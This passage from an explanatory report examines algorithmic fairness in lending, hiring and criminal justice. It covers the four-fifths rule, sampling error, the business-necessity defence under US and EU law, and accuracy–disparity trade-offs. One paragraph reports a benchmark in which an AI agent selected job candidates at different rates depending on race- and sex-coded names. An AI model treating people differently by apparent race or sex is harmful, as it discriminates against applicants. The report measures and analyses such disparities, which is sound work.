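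Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, replace exact demographic parity with the four-fifths rule and check which other criteria can hold alongside it. Any one of the six others they consider can. Some pairs of criteria are compatible with the rule only within limits, and the limit for equal opportunity with predictive parity follows from an identity used earlier, which holds in each group:

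selection rate × PPV = base rate × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, the ratio of selection rates equals the ratio of base rates. A model can then meet the four-fifths rule only if the lower base rate is at least 80% of the higher one. The lender's base-rate ratio is 0.786, just below that threshold.

These results show which combinations of rates are arithmetically possible, but a possible combination may still be useless. For example, Defrance and De Bie do not rule out lotteries, so they count demographic parity and equalized odds as compatible.

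Now suppose that TPR and PPV get the same tolerance as selection rates, so that in each case the lower figure must be at least 80% of the higher. Rearranging the equation gives

p_B/p_A = (s_B/s_A) × (PPV_B/PPV_A) × (TPR_A/TPR_B)

where p is the base rate and s the selection rate. Each ratio on the right can be as low as 0.8, so the lower base rate can be as little as 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the higher one. Base rates of 40% and 21% would be within the limit, but 40% and 20% would not. To get that far, the lender would have to use up all three tolerances at once. Group B would have fewer approvals and less reliable ones, while its future repayers would have a better chance of a loan than A's.

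### What real datasets allow

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They did not explore how much room this leaves in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues tried to measure that room in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) for the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate (for a lender, the share of future repayers it refuses) and PPV.

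They first counted the possible combinations of these rates on a grid with steps of one percentage point, for base rates from 1% to 99%. When the rates had to match exactly, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When the rates could differ by up to 10 points, they found 199,314. The totals depend on the grid, so only the increase is informative. With a 5-point tolerance, they found many combinations for base-rate gaps below 20 points, especially when both base rates were near 50%.

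If accuracy takes the place of PPV, a formula gives the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can meet the tolerance:

share = 4t/d − 4t²/d²

Here t is the tolerance and d is the base-rate gap, with d at least twice t. For the lender's 12-point gap, a tolerance of 5 points allows 97% of the pairs and one of 2 points allows 56%. Many of those pairs belong to models that predict no better than chance, so the formula is more useful for ruling out combinations than for establishing that a good model exists.

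Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese credit customers, Bangladeshi patients at risk of diabetes and respondents to a US census survey. These gave 32 combinations of a prediction task and a trait such as sex, race or education. For each combination, an optimization program searched for a list of people to select in which every group's three rates were between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. About 30% of the people on each list had to be wrongly selected, to imitate an imperfect model.

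The program found suitable lists of every size in 15 of the 32 tests and of some sizes in another 14. It found none in the remaining three:

| Task and trait | Lowest base rate | Highest base rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian language exam, by sex | 4.3% | 10.7% | 6.4 points | 0.40 |
| German exam, by urban or rural area | 8.6% | 27.0% | 18.4 points | 0.32 |
| Credit default, by education | 10.5% | 25.4% | 14.9 points | 0.41 |

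The ratio of the base rates explains these failures better than the gap between them does. A 6-point gap was too large on the language exam, but the program found lists of every size for a census income task with an 11-point gap (36% for women and 47% for men). In every test where the lowest base rate was at least 49% of the highest, at least one list worked. With only 32 tests, that figure is a rough guide to where tolerance stops helping.

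The study's main limitation is that its program was given everyone's actual outcome and could use it to determine which errors to make. The study shows that an approximately fair selection exists, but a model that has to predict the outcomes may not find it. Bell and colleagues leave open how to build a model that would, and cite one attempt at an algorithm, by Brian Hsu and colleagues in 2022.

The program did not have to keep selection rates close, which matters even more for legal purposes. In the census income task by race, base rates ranged from 25% to 45%, and the program found lists containing up to half of the people. If TPR and PPV were equal across those groups, the impact ratio would be only 0.56. A model could therefore pass all three of the study's tests and still give a plaintiff a strong statistical case.

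### Several traits at once

Employers and lenders have to consider several protected traits, and people belong to more than one group. Dividing groups further never narrows the range of base rates, because a group's base rate is an average of its subgroups' rates. In the census income task, the largest gap in base rates was 11 points by sex, 20 by race and 30 by race and sex together. The 30-point gap is between white men, at 52%, and women in the "other" race category, at 22%.

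A wider range should make approximate fairness harder, and in this task the largest workable list fell from 50% of people when the program compared races to 35% when it compared combinations of race and sex. But the workable range narrowed in only this one of the five census tasks, while it stayed the same in two and widened in two. This may be because the program measures each group against a reference group, which changes when the groups are divided. Bell and colleagues still advise developers to examine intersections, and their results suggest that some options will often remain when they do.

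A model can also pass for each trait separately and fail for combinations of traits. Suppose an employer interviews 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. The interview rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but white women and Black men have an impact ratio of 0.67 compared with the other two groups. The four-fifths rule refers to any "race, sex, or ethnic group" and does not mention combinations.

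Small tolerances can also add up across many criteria. In the geometric framework of Matsui Smola and Smola, a model that stays within a tolerance ε on each of m independent criteria can still leave a combined difference of up to √m × ε between the groups. With 25 criteria, the combined difference can be as large as five times the tolerance on each one.

### Small samples

A model that treats two groups identically can still fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Suppose that two groups of 50 people apply and everybody has a 50% chance of selection. If X and Y are the numbers selected from each group, the rule fails when the smaller number is less than 80% of the larger. By symmetry, we can add up the cases where Y is larger and double the total:

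P(fail) = 2 × Σ P(Y = y) × P(X < 0.8y)

With binomial probabilities, this comes to 26%. The same method gives these results for other cases, always assuming that the true selection rates are equal:

| Groups | True selection rate | Chance of an impact ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 200 | 50% | 3% |
| Two groups of 50 | 50% | 26% |
| Two groups of 50 | 10% | 69% |
| Four groups of 50 | 50% | 67% |

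The figure for four groups compares the lowest rate with the highest, as an auditor might do for Black and white men and women. At a 10% selection rate, the employer expects to pick only five people from each group, so picking one or two more or fewer can change the result.

In *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) found the same problem when they simulated employers that screen applicants in two stages. With 200 applicants, 12% from a minority group, and no real difference between the groups, the rule falsely indicated adverse impact in 10% to 35% of cases. They also simulated a cognitive test followed by a structured interview, with realistic differences in average scores, and about 75% of those employers failed the rule. An employer that sees a low ratio in a small sample can't tell from the ratio alone whether it reflects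 a real difference.

Chance can also hide a disparity. If the true selection rates are 50% and 35%, their ratio is 0.7, which is below the four-fifths threshold, but a model with 50 applicants per group still passes about 29% of the time.

Roth and colleagues suggest running a significance test when the ratio is low. For two groups of 50 with equal true rates of 50%, requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96 cuts the false alarm rate from 26% to about 6%. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of recommendations by the hiring vendor pymetrics, applies both conditions to each job position separately. It also reports results corrected for multiple testing, because a vendor that serves hundreds of positions would otherwise see some significant disparities by chance.

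The ratio and the significance test can also disagree. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents treat people differently when their names suggest a different race or sex. Only one of its 34 comparisons failed the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio below 0.8. The agent selected 50% of candidates with names coded as white and male and 65% of those with names coded as Black and female. A separate randomization test found significant differences in that comparison and in three others that passed the rule. The benchmark used only 24 invented profiles, so it is a screening exercise and not evidence about any employer's applicants.

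Requiring significance also makes real disparities easier to miss. In the example with true rates of 50% and 35%, the share of models that go undetected rises from 29% to about two-thirds. More data reduces both kinds of mistake. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the regulation that Watkins and Chen reproduce allows evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A small employer may have almost no such evidence, even when its vendor has plenty from supplying the same model to many employers.

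## What does the business-necessity defence let a developer keep?

The lender approves applicants in group B at two-thirds of the rate for group A, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Where the law allows disparate-impact claims, the lender may have to justify its model, but it does not have to equalize approval rates. If a court accepts the justification and nobody offers a better alternative, the lender can leave the whole 20-point gap in place.

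This makes the conflict between demographic parity and sufficiency less serious in law than in mathematics. No model can satisfy both when base rates differ, but a defendant doesn't have to. What a developer may keep depends on how strong the justification has to be and who has to prove what. Congress, the courts and the Justice Department have disagreed about this for decades.

### From *Griggs* to the 1991 Act

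In *Griggs*, Burger called business necessity "the touchstone" and said employers must show that a requirement has a "manifest relationship" to the job. A vice-president of Duke Power testified only that the company expected its diploma and test requirements to improve the workforce in general. The pass marks would screen out about half of all high school graduates. Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract". That standard would be a problem for a vendor selling one general employability score for every position.

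The last step of a claim comes from *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). The Supreme Court reasoned that if another test would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect, that is evidence that the employer was using its own test as a pretext for discrimination.

*Wards Cove* (1989) made the defence much easier for employers to use. Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the lines at salmon canneries, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, which the workers then had to persuade the court was inadequate. A practice had to serve legitimate goals "in a significant way" but did not have to be essential. Any alternative the workers proposed had to be equally effective, taking its cost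 into account.

Congress reversed part of *Wards Cove* in 1991. An employer must now "demonstrate" its justification, and Title VII defines "demonstrate" to include the burden of persuasion, but Congress left "business necessity" undefined. It told courts to judge alternatives under the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. It is arguable whether that law included the "equally effective" requirement. The date seems to exclude it, but four justices had already endorsed it, without a majority, in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* in 1988.

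In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court compared the housing defence to business necessity and required courts to give defendants room to explain the valid interests behind their policies. The Court described an alternative as one that "serves the entity's legitimate needs", but did not settle whether it must serve them as well as the challenged policy does.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

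In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on June 9 that it was not. Its lawyers see disparate impact as a way to detect employers who probably meant to discriminate, and they argue that any broader liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. To avoid that, they would limit Title VII claims in three ways.

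Under the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, an employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job-related. The aptitude tests and diploma rule that Duke Power used in *Griggs* would therefore be presumed job-related. The Office attributes the *Griggs* decision to a serious risk that the company had discriminated on purpose, but the Court decided the case on the basis that it had not. Even the *Wards Cove* majority refused to accept an "insubstantial justification", because employers could then discriminate through spurious neutral rules.

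Plaintiffs would also have to show, from the complaint onwards, that one specific practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. The statute does require a particular practice, but the test's strictness depends largely on what counts as an outside factor. If unequal schooling lowers one group's test scores, an employer might say that the schools caused the disparity. Burger attributed the gap in *Griggs* partly to inferior segregated schools and still held that the employer had to justify its test. If a model combines hundreds of features, plaintiffs can use another clause of the 1991 Act, which lets them challenge a whole decision process if they prove that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

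Finally, the plaintiff would have to prove that an available alternative has less disparate impact and works "just as well" when its cost and other burdens are considered. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment prevails. That would decide many cases about models, since data scientists can nearly always debate some part of a comparison between two scores.

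Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, says the opinion binds only the EEOC. When the firm wrote, no court had yet considered the proposed limits. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects employers to raise the same arguments in court, and expects the EEOC to send more applicants straight to court without investigating their claims. The opinion does not address age discrimination.

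Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a reply on July 1, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that Title VII has never covered motives alone, because since 1964 it has barred practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also expect a presumption of job-relatedness to encourage employers to buy screening software that nobody has tested against the requirements of the job.

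Seven civil rights groups (listed in Ms. Magazine, 2026) raised further objections in a joint explainer from the National Women's Law Center (2026). They argue that the Justice Department borrowed from *Wards Cove*, even though Congress had rejected that case's rule on the burden of persuasion, and from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights decision. To show how much weight such opinions carry, they note that a federal court in California rejected the same office's reading of another statute in March.

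The critics have the stronger case on job-relatedness, because a presumption in the employer's favour is hard to reconcile with a statute that makes the employer demonstrate it. The Justice Department has a stronger argument when it asks for an equally effective alternative, because that idea predates *Wards Cove*. How the present Supreme Court would rule is uncertain. In *Callais* it narrowed another civil rights statute by requiring a strong inference of intent, and it could read Title VII the same way.

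### Is accuracy a business necessity?

A developer's natural defence is that the model predicts well. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that accurately predicting a job-related outcome would usually satisfy the business-necessity test. Pauline Kim replied in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that this makes the defence almost automatic, since such a model only finds correlations. Kim would require employers to show that the model is statistically valid and that the relationship it relies on is meaningful.

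Accuracy is good evidence of a business need, but it should not be treated as the need itself. If it were, any slightly less accurate alternative would fail by definition, and the last step of a claim, which considers such alternatives, would serve little purpose. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar argument in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). A transit police force in Philadelphia required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which almost 60% of men and about 12% of women could do. The employer argued that fitter officers are better officers. The court held that a cutoff must reflect the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully, and sent the case back. The employer eventually won with evidence that 70% to 90% of people who passed the run met its standards for the work, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed. Not every court demands this much,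 but a developer would be wise to have such evidence for its threshold as well as its score.

Accuracy also depends on the label, the recorded outcome that the developer trains the model to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that helped a hospital choose patients for a program of extra care. The program was for people with complex health needs, but the developer had trained the model to predict medical costs.

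Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same health costs, so an auditor who checked calibration against cost, the model's label, would have found little wrong. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-scoring group when the label was total cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

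In that case, the developer could reduce the disparity without sacrificing the program's purpose, because the cost label served that purpose badly. When the researchers worked with the developer on a label that combined cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84%. A hospital could defend the original label if it only wanted to forecast its budget, but it would struggle to do so if it wanted to find the sickest patients, at least under a law that required it to justify the disparity.

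Courts do not always require the label to match the final aim. In the Supreme Court case *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C. failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The city had evidence that scores predicted results in the training course, but not that they predicted performance as a police officer. The majority accepted the training-course evidence. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Civil Service Commission, whose instructions the majority relied on, had told the Court that the city had not met the Commission's guidelines.

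That decision gives a developer some room to use an intermediate outcome, such as completing training. It gives a developer much less room to use a model that predicts which applicants a recruiter would have picked, because those predictions can be extremely accurate without being evidence of who does the job well.

### What a validation study must show

The Uniform Guidelines recognise three ways to validate a selection procedure:

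- Criterion-related validity: data show that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important parts of the work. Most machine-learned scores depend on this.
- Content validity: the procedure is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist.
- Construct validity: the procedure measures a characteristic, such as patience, that data show to be important for the job.

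The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for the first method, 19 for the second and 25 for the third, and regards this as far more than business necessity requires. Employers don't always need a formal study in court, and in *Watson* four Supreme Court justices thought that even standardized tests could be defended without one. But someone still has to show why the score matters, and *Albemarle* shows how a study can fail to do so.

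Shortly before trial, the paper company in that case hired a psychologist who compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Court found several faults with the study. The tests predicted performance in some groups of jobs but not in others. Nobody could tell what the supervisors had meant by a good worker. The study concentrated on higher-level jobs, although the company used the tests to fill lower-level ones. It covered experienced, mostly white employees, while many applicants were young, inexperienced and not white.

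A machine-learned score can have all of these faults. A vendor may pool many jobs to get enough data, and the score may then predict well on average but not at all for some of those jobs. Performance ratings may reflect managers' habits more than employees' work. An employer has outcomes only for the people it hired, who can differ a lot from the people it rejected. Machine learning adds other problems. A model can fit its training data closely and do much worse on new applicants, so the study has to use people who were not in the training data. If the vendor later retrains the model, evidence about the old version may no longer apply to the new one.

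As with selection rates, a large dataset makes statistical significance easy to reach. With 20,000 employees, a correlation of about 0.014 between score and performance is significant at the 5% level, although such a score explains only about 0.02% of the variation in performance. The 1978 Guidelines call for close review of a procedure that has a large adverse impact if its support comes from a large study with a low correlation. The lender's correlation of 0.59 is high enough to avoid this problem.

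In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC until 2025, gives a recent example of an employer with no evidence at all. A trucking company rejected women as drivers because of a test, although many of them had already done such work. The company settled for $500,000 in 2021. Under the June opinion, it could have started with a presumption that its test was job-related.

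### How much may an alternative cost?

Most employers could reduce a disparity if they spent enough, for example by interviewing every applicant. Title VII does not set an amount they must spend. Under the Justice Department's reading, they need not spend anything, because an alternative that costs more is not equally effective. The statute, read with *Albemarle*, could instead require an employer to accept a small cost if the alternative still meets its legitimate needs.

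HUD has written both answers into housing regulations. Its 2020 rule required a plaintiff to prove that an alternative would work "in an equally effective manner without imposing materially greater costs". The rule it reinstated in 2023 requires that another practice with a less discriminatory effect "could" serve the defendant's interests. When HUD first adopted that wording in 2013, it declined to add "equally effective", partly because the phrase came from *Wards Cove* and partly because many housing practices are hard to measure that precisely.

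Even the reinstated version doesn't require a lender to accept unlimited costs, since a practice that produced heavy losses would not serve the lender's interests. But a judge can still decide that a slightly less profitable model is good enough. Under the 2020 version, a defendant only had to produce evidence that its policy advanced a valid interest, whereas under the reinstated version it must prove, without relying on speculation, that the policy is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate interest.

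### Legitimate aims and proportionate means in Europe

European courts put more of the burden on the defendant. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a German department store had excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The European Court of Justice held that the store had to show that it had a real business need and that the exclusion was appropriate and necessary to meet it. The exclusion isn't necessary if a less harmful practice would meet the need, so the defendant has to address alternatives as part of its own case.

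Under EU law, a practice can also fail because it does too much harm for what it achieves, a separate test that Title VII lacks. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria had tried to prevent tampering by placing meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, compared with about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. But even if no other method worked, the national court had to consider whether the harm to residents, who could not read their meters and felt stigmatised, was out of proportion to that aim.

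Judges in Great Britain take a similar approach under the Equality Act. In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), a legal adviser nearing retirement needed a law degree to reach the top pay grade but didn't have time to finish one. The UK Supreme Court sent the case back to the tribunal to weigh the rule's effect on people in that position against its importance to the employer. British courts have also held that saving money alone cannot justify discrimination, although an organisation's need to live within its means can count. A lender could therefore have difficulty defending a more discriminatory model only because it was slightly cheaper. The aim of not lending to people who can't repay would be a safer justification.

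### The lender's original rule

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $500 and a default costs it $500. The average high scorer then earns the lender $300, and the average low scorer would cost it $300. If the lender can prove those figures, its rule of approving only high scorers is solidly justified under any of these standards. The label is also close to the lender's aim, because the score predicts repayment and the lender wants loans repaid.

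The readings diverge once somebody proposes an alternative. Imagine a rival model that ignores group membership and produces these results:

| | Original model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A and B | 600 and 400 | 580 and 430 |
| Loans repaid in A and B | 480 and 320 | 464 and 338 |
| Defaults in A and B | 120 and 80 | 116 and 92 |
| Profit | $300,000 | $297,000 |
| Approval gap | 20 points | 15 points |
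| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The rival closes a quarter of the gap and costs the lender 1% of its profit. Here is how the lender might fare if it refused to switch, borrowing the employment standards for comparison:

| Standard | Who must prove the justification | What the alternative must do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wards Cove* (1989) | Plaintiff must disprove it | Be equally effective, cost included | Lender keeps its model |
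| Title VII since 1991, strict reading | Defendant | Serve the defendant's legitimate needs | Lender may have to switch |
| Justice Department opinion (2026) | Defendant, helped by a presumption | Be equally effective, cost included | Lender keeps its model |
| HUD's 2020 version | Plaintiff must disprove it | Be equally effective, without materially greater costs | Lender probably keeps its model |
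| HUD's reinstated version | Defendant | Be able to serve the defendant's interests | Lender probably has to switch |
| EU and Great Britain | Defendant | Defendant must show that nothing less harmful would do | Lender probably has to switch |

If the loans are mortgages, HUD's reinstated version is the closest guide, though a court could read the Fair Housing Act more leniently. For other loans, the lender might never reach this stage under federal law. Even on the strict readings, a lender that switched would approve 58% of group A and 43% of group B. That gap would be lawful unless somebody found a model with a smaller gap that still served the lender well enough.

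## Can disparities be cut without losing accuracy or calibration?

The alternative model that could defeat the lender's business-necessity defence cut the approval gap from 20 points to 15 and reduced profit by only 1%. Researchers disagree about how often developers can find such a model. Some have proved that reducing disparities lowers accuracy, while others have reported almost no loss. These findings can be reconciled because the proofs concern the best possible model and the reports concern models that people actually build.

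### The best possible model

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied rules for detaining defendants before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, given everything the court knows, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. A rule's value is the average over all defendants of

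d × (p − c)

where d is 1 if the rule detains the defendant and 0 if it does not. Each defendant adds to this average separately, so the best rule detains everyone with p above c and nobody else. That is a single threshold for all groups, like the lender's. The best rule with equal detention rates, or with equal false-positive rates, generally needs a different threshold for each group. It therefore detains some people whose risk is below c or releases some whose risk is above it, which lowers the average.

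Equal base rates would not remove this cost. Two groups can have the same average risk but different shares of people above the threshold.

To see how large the cost might be, Corbett-Davies and his coauthors trained a model on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data. It predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Each of the fairer rules did worse on safety:

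| Requirement | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The proof assumes that p is correct and uses all the available information, and that the predicted outcome is the one the decision-maker cares about. Few deployed models meet all these conditions.

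### The accuracy–disparity frontier

On a graph of accuracy against the approval gap, the accuracy–disparity frontier is the line through the models with the highest accuracy that the available data allow for each size of gap. A model below this line can be improved on either measure without worsening the other, but once a model is on the line, its gap can be reduced only by lowering accuracy.

If the lender has only its two scores and each applicant's group, its frontier is a straight line from 80% accuracy with a 20-point gap to 74% accuracy with no gap. Narrowing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. The loss is this large because nobody scores near the threshold, so the lender can narrow the gap only by refusing people with an 80% chance of repaying or approving people with a 20% chance.

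A finer score makes the first steps much cheaper. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and, around it, each group of 1,000 has 10 applicants for every percentage point of the score. The lender raises A's threshold to 0.51 and lowers B's to 0.49. This changes the decision for 10 people in each group and narrows the gap by 2 points. All 20 people have close to an even chance of repaying, so the lender loses only about 0.2 correct decisions out of 2,000. If the thresholds move further, the loss grows with the square of the reduction:

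accuracy lost = (reduction in gap)² / 4

| Reduction in gap | Accuracy lost, evenly spread scores | Accuracy lost, lender's two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.01 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 points | 0.25 points | 3 points |
| 20 points | 1 point | 6 points |

Suppose a second lender has the same two-score data but a carelessly built model, with 77% accuracy and a 20-point gap. The frontier includes a model with the same accuracy and a gap of only 10 points, so this lender could halve its gap without losing accuracy. This does not contradict Corbett-Davies's theorem, because the careless model was not optimal.

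The frontier also depends on the data. The rival model is 79.7% accurate with a 15-point gap, but the two scores allow at most 78.5% accuracy at that gap. The rival must therefore use information that the original score leaves out.

### Model multiplicity

Many models can have about the same accuracy but differ in other ways, including their disparities. This is called model multiplicity. It arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, the sample of data and the list of features. Two models that are each 80% accurate can disagree about up to 40% of applicants if their errors affect different people.

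*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes from this that in nearly all cases a model with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative. If that is right, the last step of a disparate-impact claim becomes far more useful to plaintiffs.

However, multiplicity does not guarantee that anyone can find the better model in advance. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that one can almost always identify an alternative in retrospect, on a fixed set of people, but that it is much harder to know how it will perform on new ones. With hindsight, our lender could approve exactly 500 people in each group and be right 94% of the time by refusing 60 future repayers in A and approving 60 future defaulters in B. No real model could pick out the 1,000 people to approve beforehand.

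*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a developer can reduce disparity by retraining alone, using three public datasets on income, employment and mortgages and three common types of model. After about 60 retrained models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases the gains became extremely small after fewer than ten. Retraining is therefore an easy first step, but a developer who wants a large reduction will probably have to change something more basic, such as the features or the label.

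A more systematic search can also show that no alternative exists within a given class of models. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, built one for linear models, which add up weighted features. Their program looks for the weights that give the smallest disparity, subject to two conditions:

- The new model refuses no larger a share of future repayers than the old one.
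- The new model approves no larger a share of future defaulters than the old one.

If no set of weights reduces the disparity while meeting both conditions on the given data, the program proves it, though a nonlinear model might still do better. Gillis and her coauthors ran the program on several consumer finance datasets and found less discriminatory models across prediction tasks. Since the conditions protect the lender's profit in a simple lending market, these reductions did not lower profit in that setting on the data examined.

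This test is stricter than requiring equal accuracy. The rival model closes a quarter of the gap and refuses slightly fewer future repayers than the original (19.8% against 20%), but it would fail the test because it approves more future defaulters (20.8% against 20%).

### What each repair does to calibration

Changing only the thresholds doesn't affect calibration, which is a property of the score. If the lender with the finer score approved people above 0.55 in A and above 0.45 in B, a score of 0.5 would still mean a 50% chance of repayment in both groups. But predictive parity could fail, because the approved borrowers in B would include people with lower scores.

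Repairs that change the scores are riskier. Adding 0.1 to every score in group B would let more of its applicants pass a common threshold, but people with a new score of 0.9 would still repay only 80% of the time. Another method, which Corbett-Davies and his coauthors attribute to Feldman and colleagues, replaces each score with the person's percentile within their own group. A single threshold then approves the same share of each group, but a percentile doesn't measure the chance of repayment.

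A developer can also add a penalty during training, so that the model minimises

prediction error + λ × disparity

where a larger λ puts more weight on reducing the disparity. The penalty can spoil calibration because it pulls the model away from the lowest prediction error, which often brings calibration with it, as *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows. Suppose it penalises the difference between the groups' average scores. Calibrated scores have to average 0.56 in A and 0.44 in B, the base rates, so a penalty strong enough to equalize the averages must break calibration in at least one group. The developer could recalibrate the scores afterwards, but that would bring the difference back.

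Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can also meet one equal-error condition, such as giving future repayers the same average score in both groups. Requiring a second such condition leads back to the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

Their method for meeting one condition is to make the score worse for the group that has the better one. It picks some members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. Our lender's future repayers average 0.714 in A and 0.636 in B, which is 0.286 and 0.364 short of a perfect score. If everyone in A scored 0.56, the shortfall there would be 0.44. The share of A's scores to replace is therefore

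(0.364 − 0.286) / (0.440 − 0.286) = 0.505

The lender would have to discard the scores of half of group A. The new scores are calibrated, since 56% of the people who now score 0.56 would repay, but the results are peculiar:

- Among future defaulters, the difference between the groups' average scores grows from 0.08 to 0.18.
- With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves everyone who scores 0.56. A's approval rate rises from 60% to 80%, while B's stays at 40%.
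- With a threshold of 0.6, the lender refuses all of those people, and A's approval rate falls to 30%.

Pleiss and his coauthors are lukewarm about the method. They prove that if the starting scores are the best available, no calibrated score can meet the condition with fewer errors, and they suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. On the COMPAS data, they could not meet even the false-positive condition, because that would have required a score for white defendants less informative than giving all of them the same number.

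Calibration is also weaker protection than it sounds, because many lenders, including the one with equal error rates, could build a calibrated score around decisions they had already made. According to *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), this works whenever, in every group, the share of approved people who repay is at least the cutoff and the share of refused people who default is more than one minus the cutoff. Even a lender that equalized approval rates by swapping 100 applicants in each group would meet both conditions with a cutoff of 0.5.

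A dishonest decision-maker can exploit the same freedom. In an example from Corbett-Davies et al., 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the rule detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. The decision-maker sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, yet the rule never detains a white defendant. To detect this, an auditor would have to check what information the scores ignore.

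### Evidence from public programs

The best-known evidence for cheap reductions comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four settings in which an organisation could help only some of the people or places that needed it:

| Setting | Whom the model selects | Groups compared |
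|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people with mental health needs who are at risk of returning to jail | Race and ethnicity |
| San Jose, California | Apartment buildings and similar properties to inspect for serious safety violations | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students over the usual age for their grade, and others |
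| DonorsChoose, a US school charity | 1,000 funding requests at risk of failing | Poorer and richer schools |

The researchers set a separate threshold for each group so that the true-positive rates would match, then tested the thresholds on people from a later period. Among people in Johnson County who would return to jail, the original models selected white people at rates 40% to 100% higher than Black people. After the change, the rates were nearly equal. Accuracy, measured as the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome, changed by no more than one percentage point in all four settings. In Johnson County, one point is five people out of 500.

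Testing on later data makes this result more convincing than a single random split would. But Rodolfa and colleagues equalized true-positive rates, whereas a disparate-impact case usually begins with selection rates. They also suggest that the trade-off may have been small because the lists were short. When a program can help only the few hundred people at highest risk, those just below the cutoff are often nearly as likely to need help as those just above it. A lender that approves half its applicants might face a larger trade-off, and Corbett-Davies's rules, which detained 30% of defendants, involved a noticeable one.

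The study gives weaker support for relying on multiplicity alone. In the first Johnson County test, every model had a significant disparity before the researchers adjusted its thresholds, so choosing the least unequal model would still have left a significant disparity.

### An evaluation in eight domains

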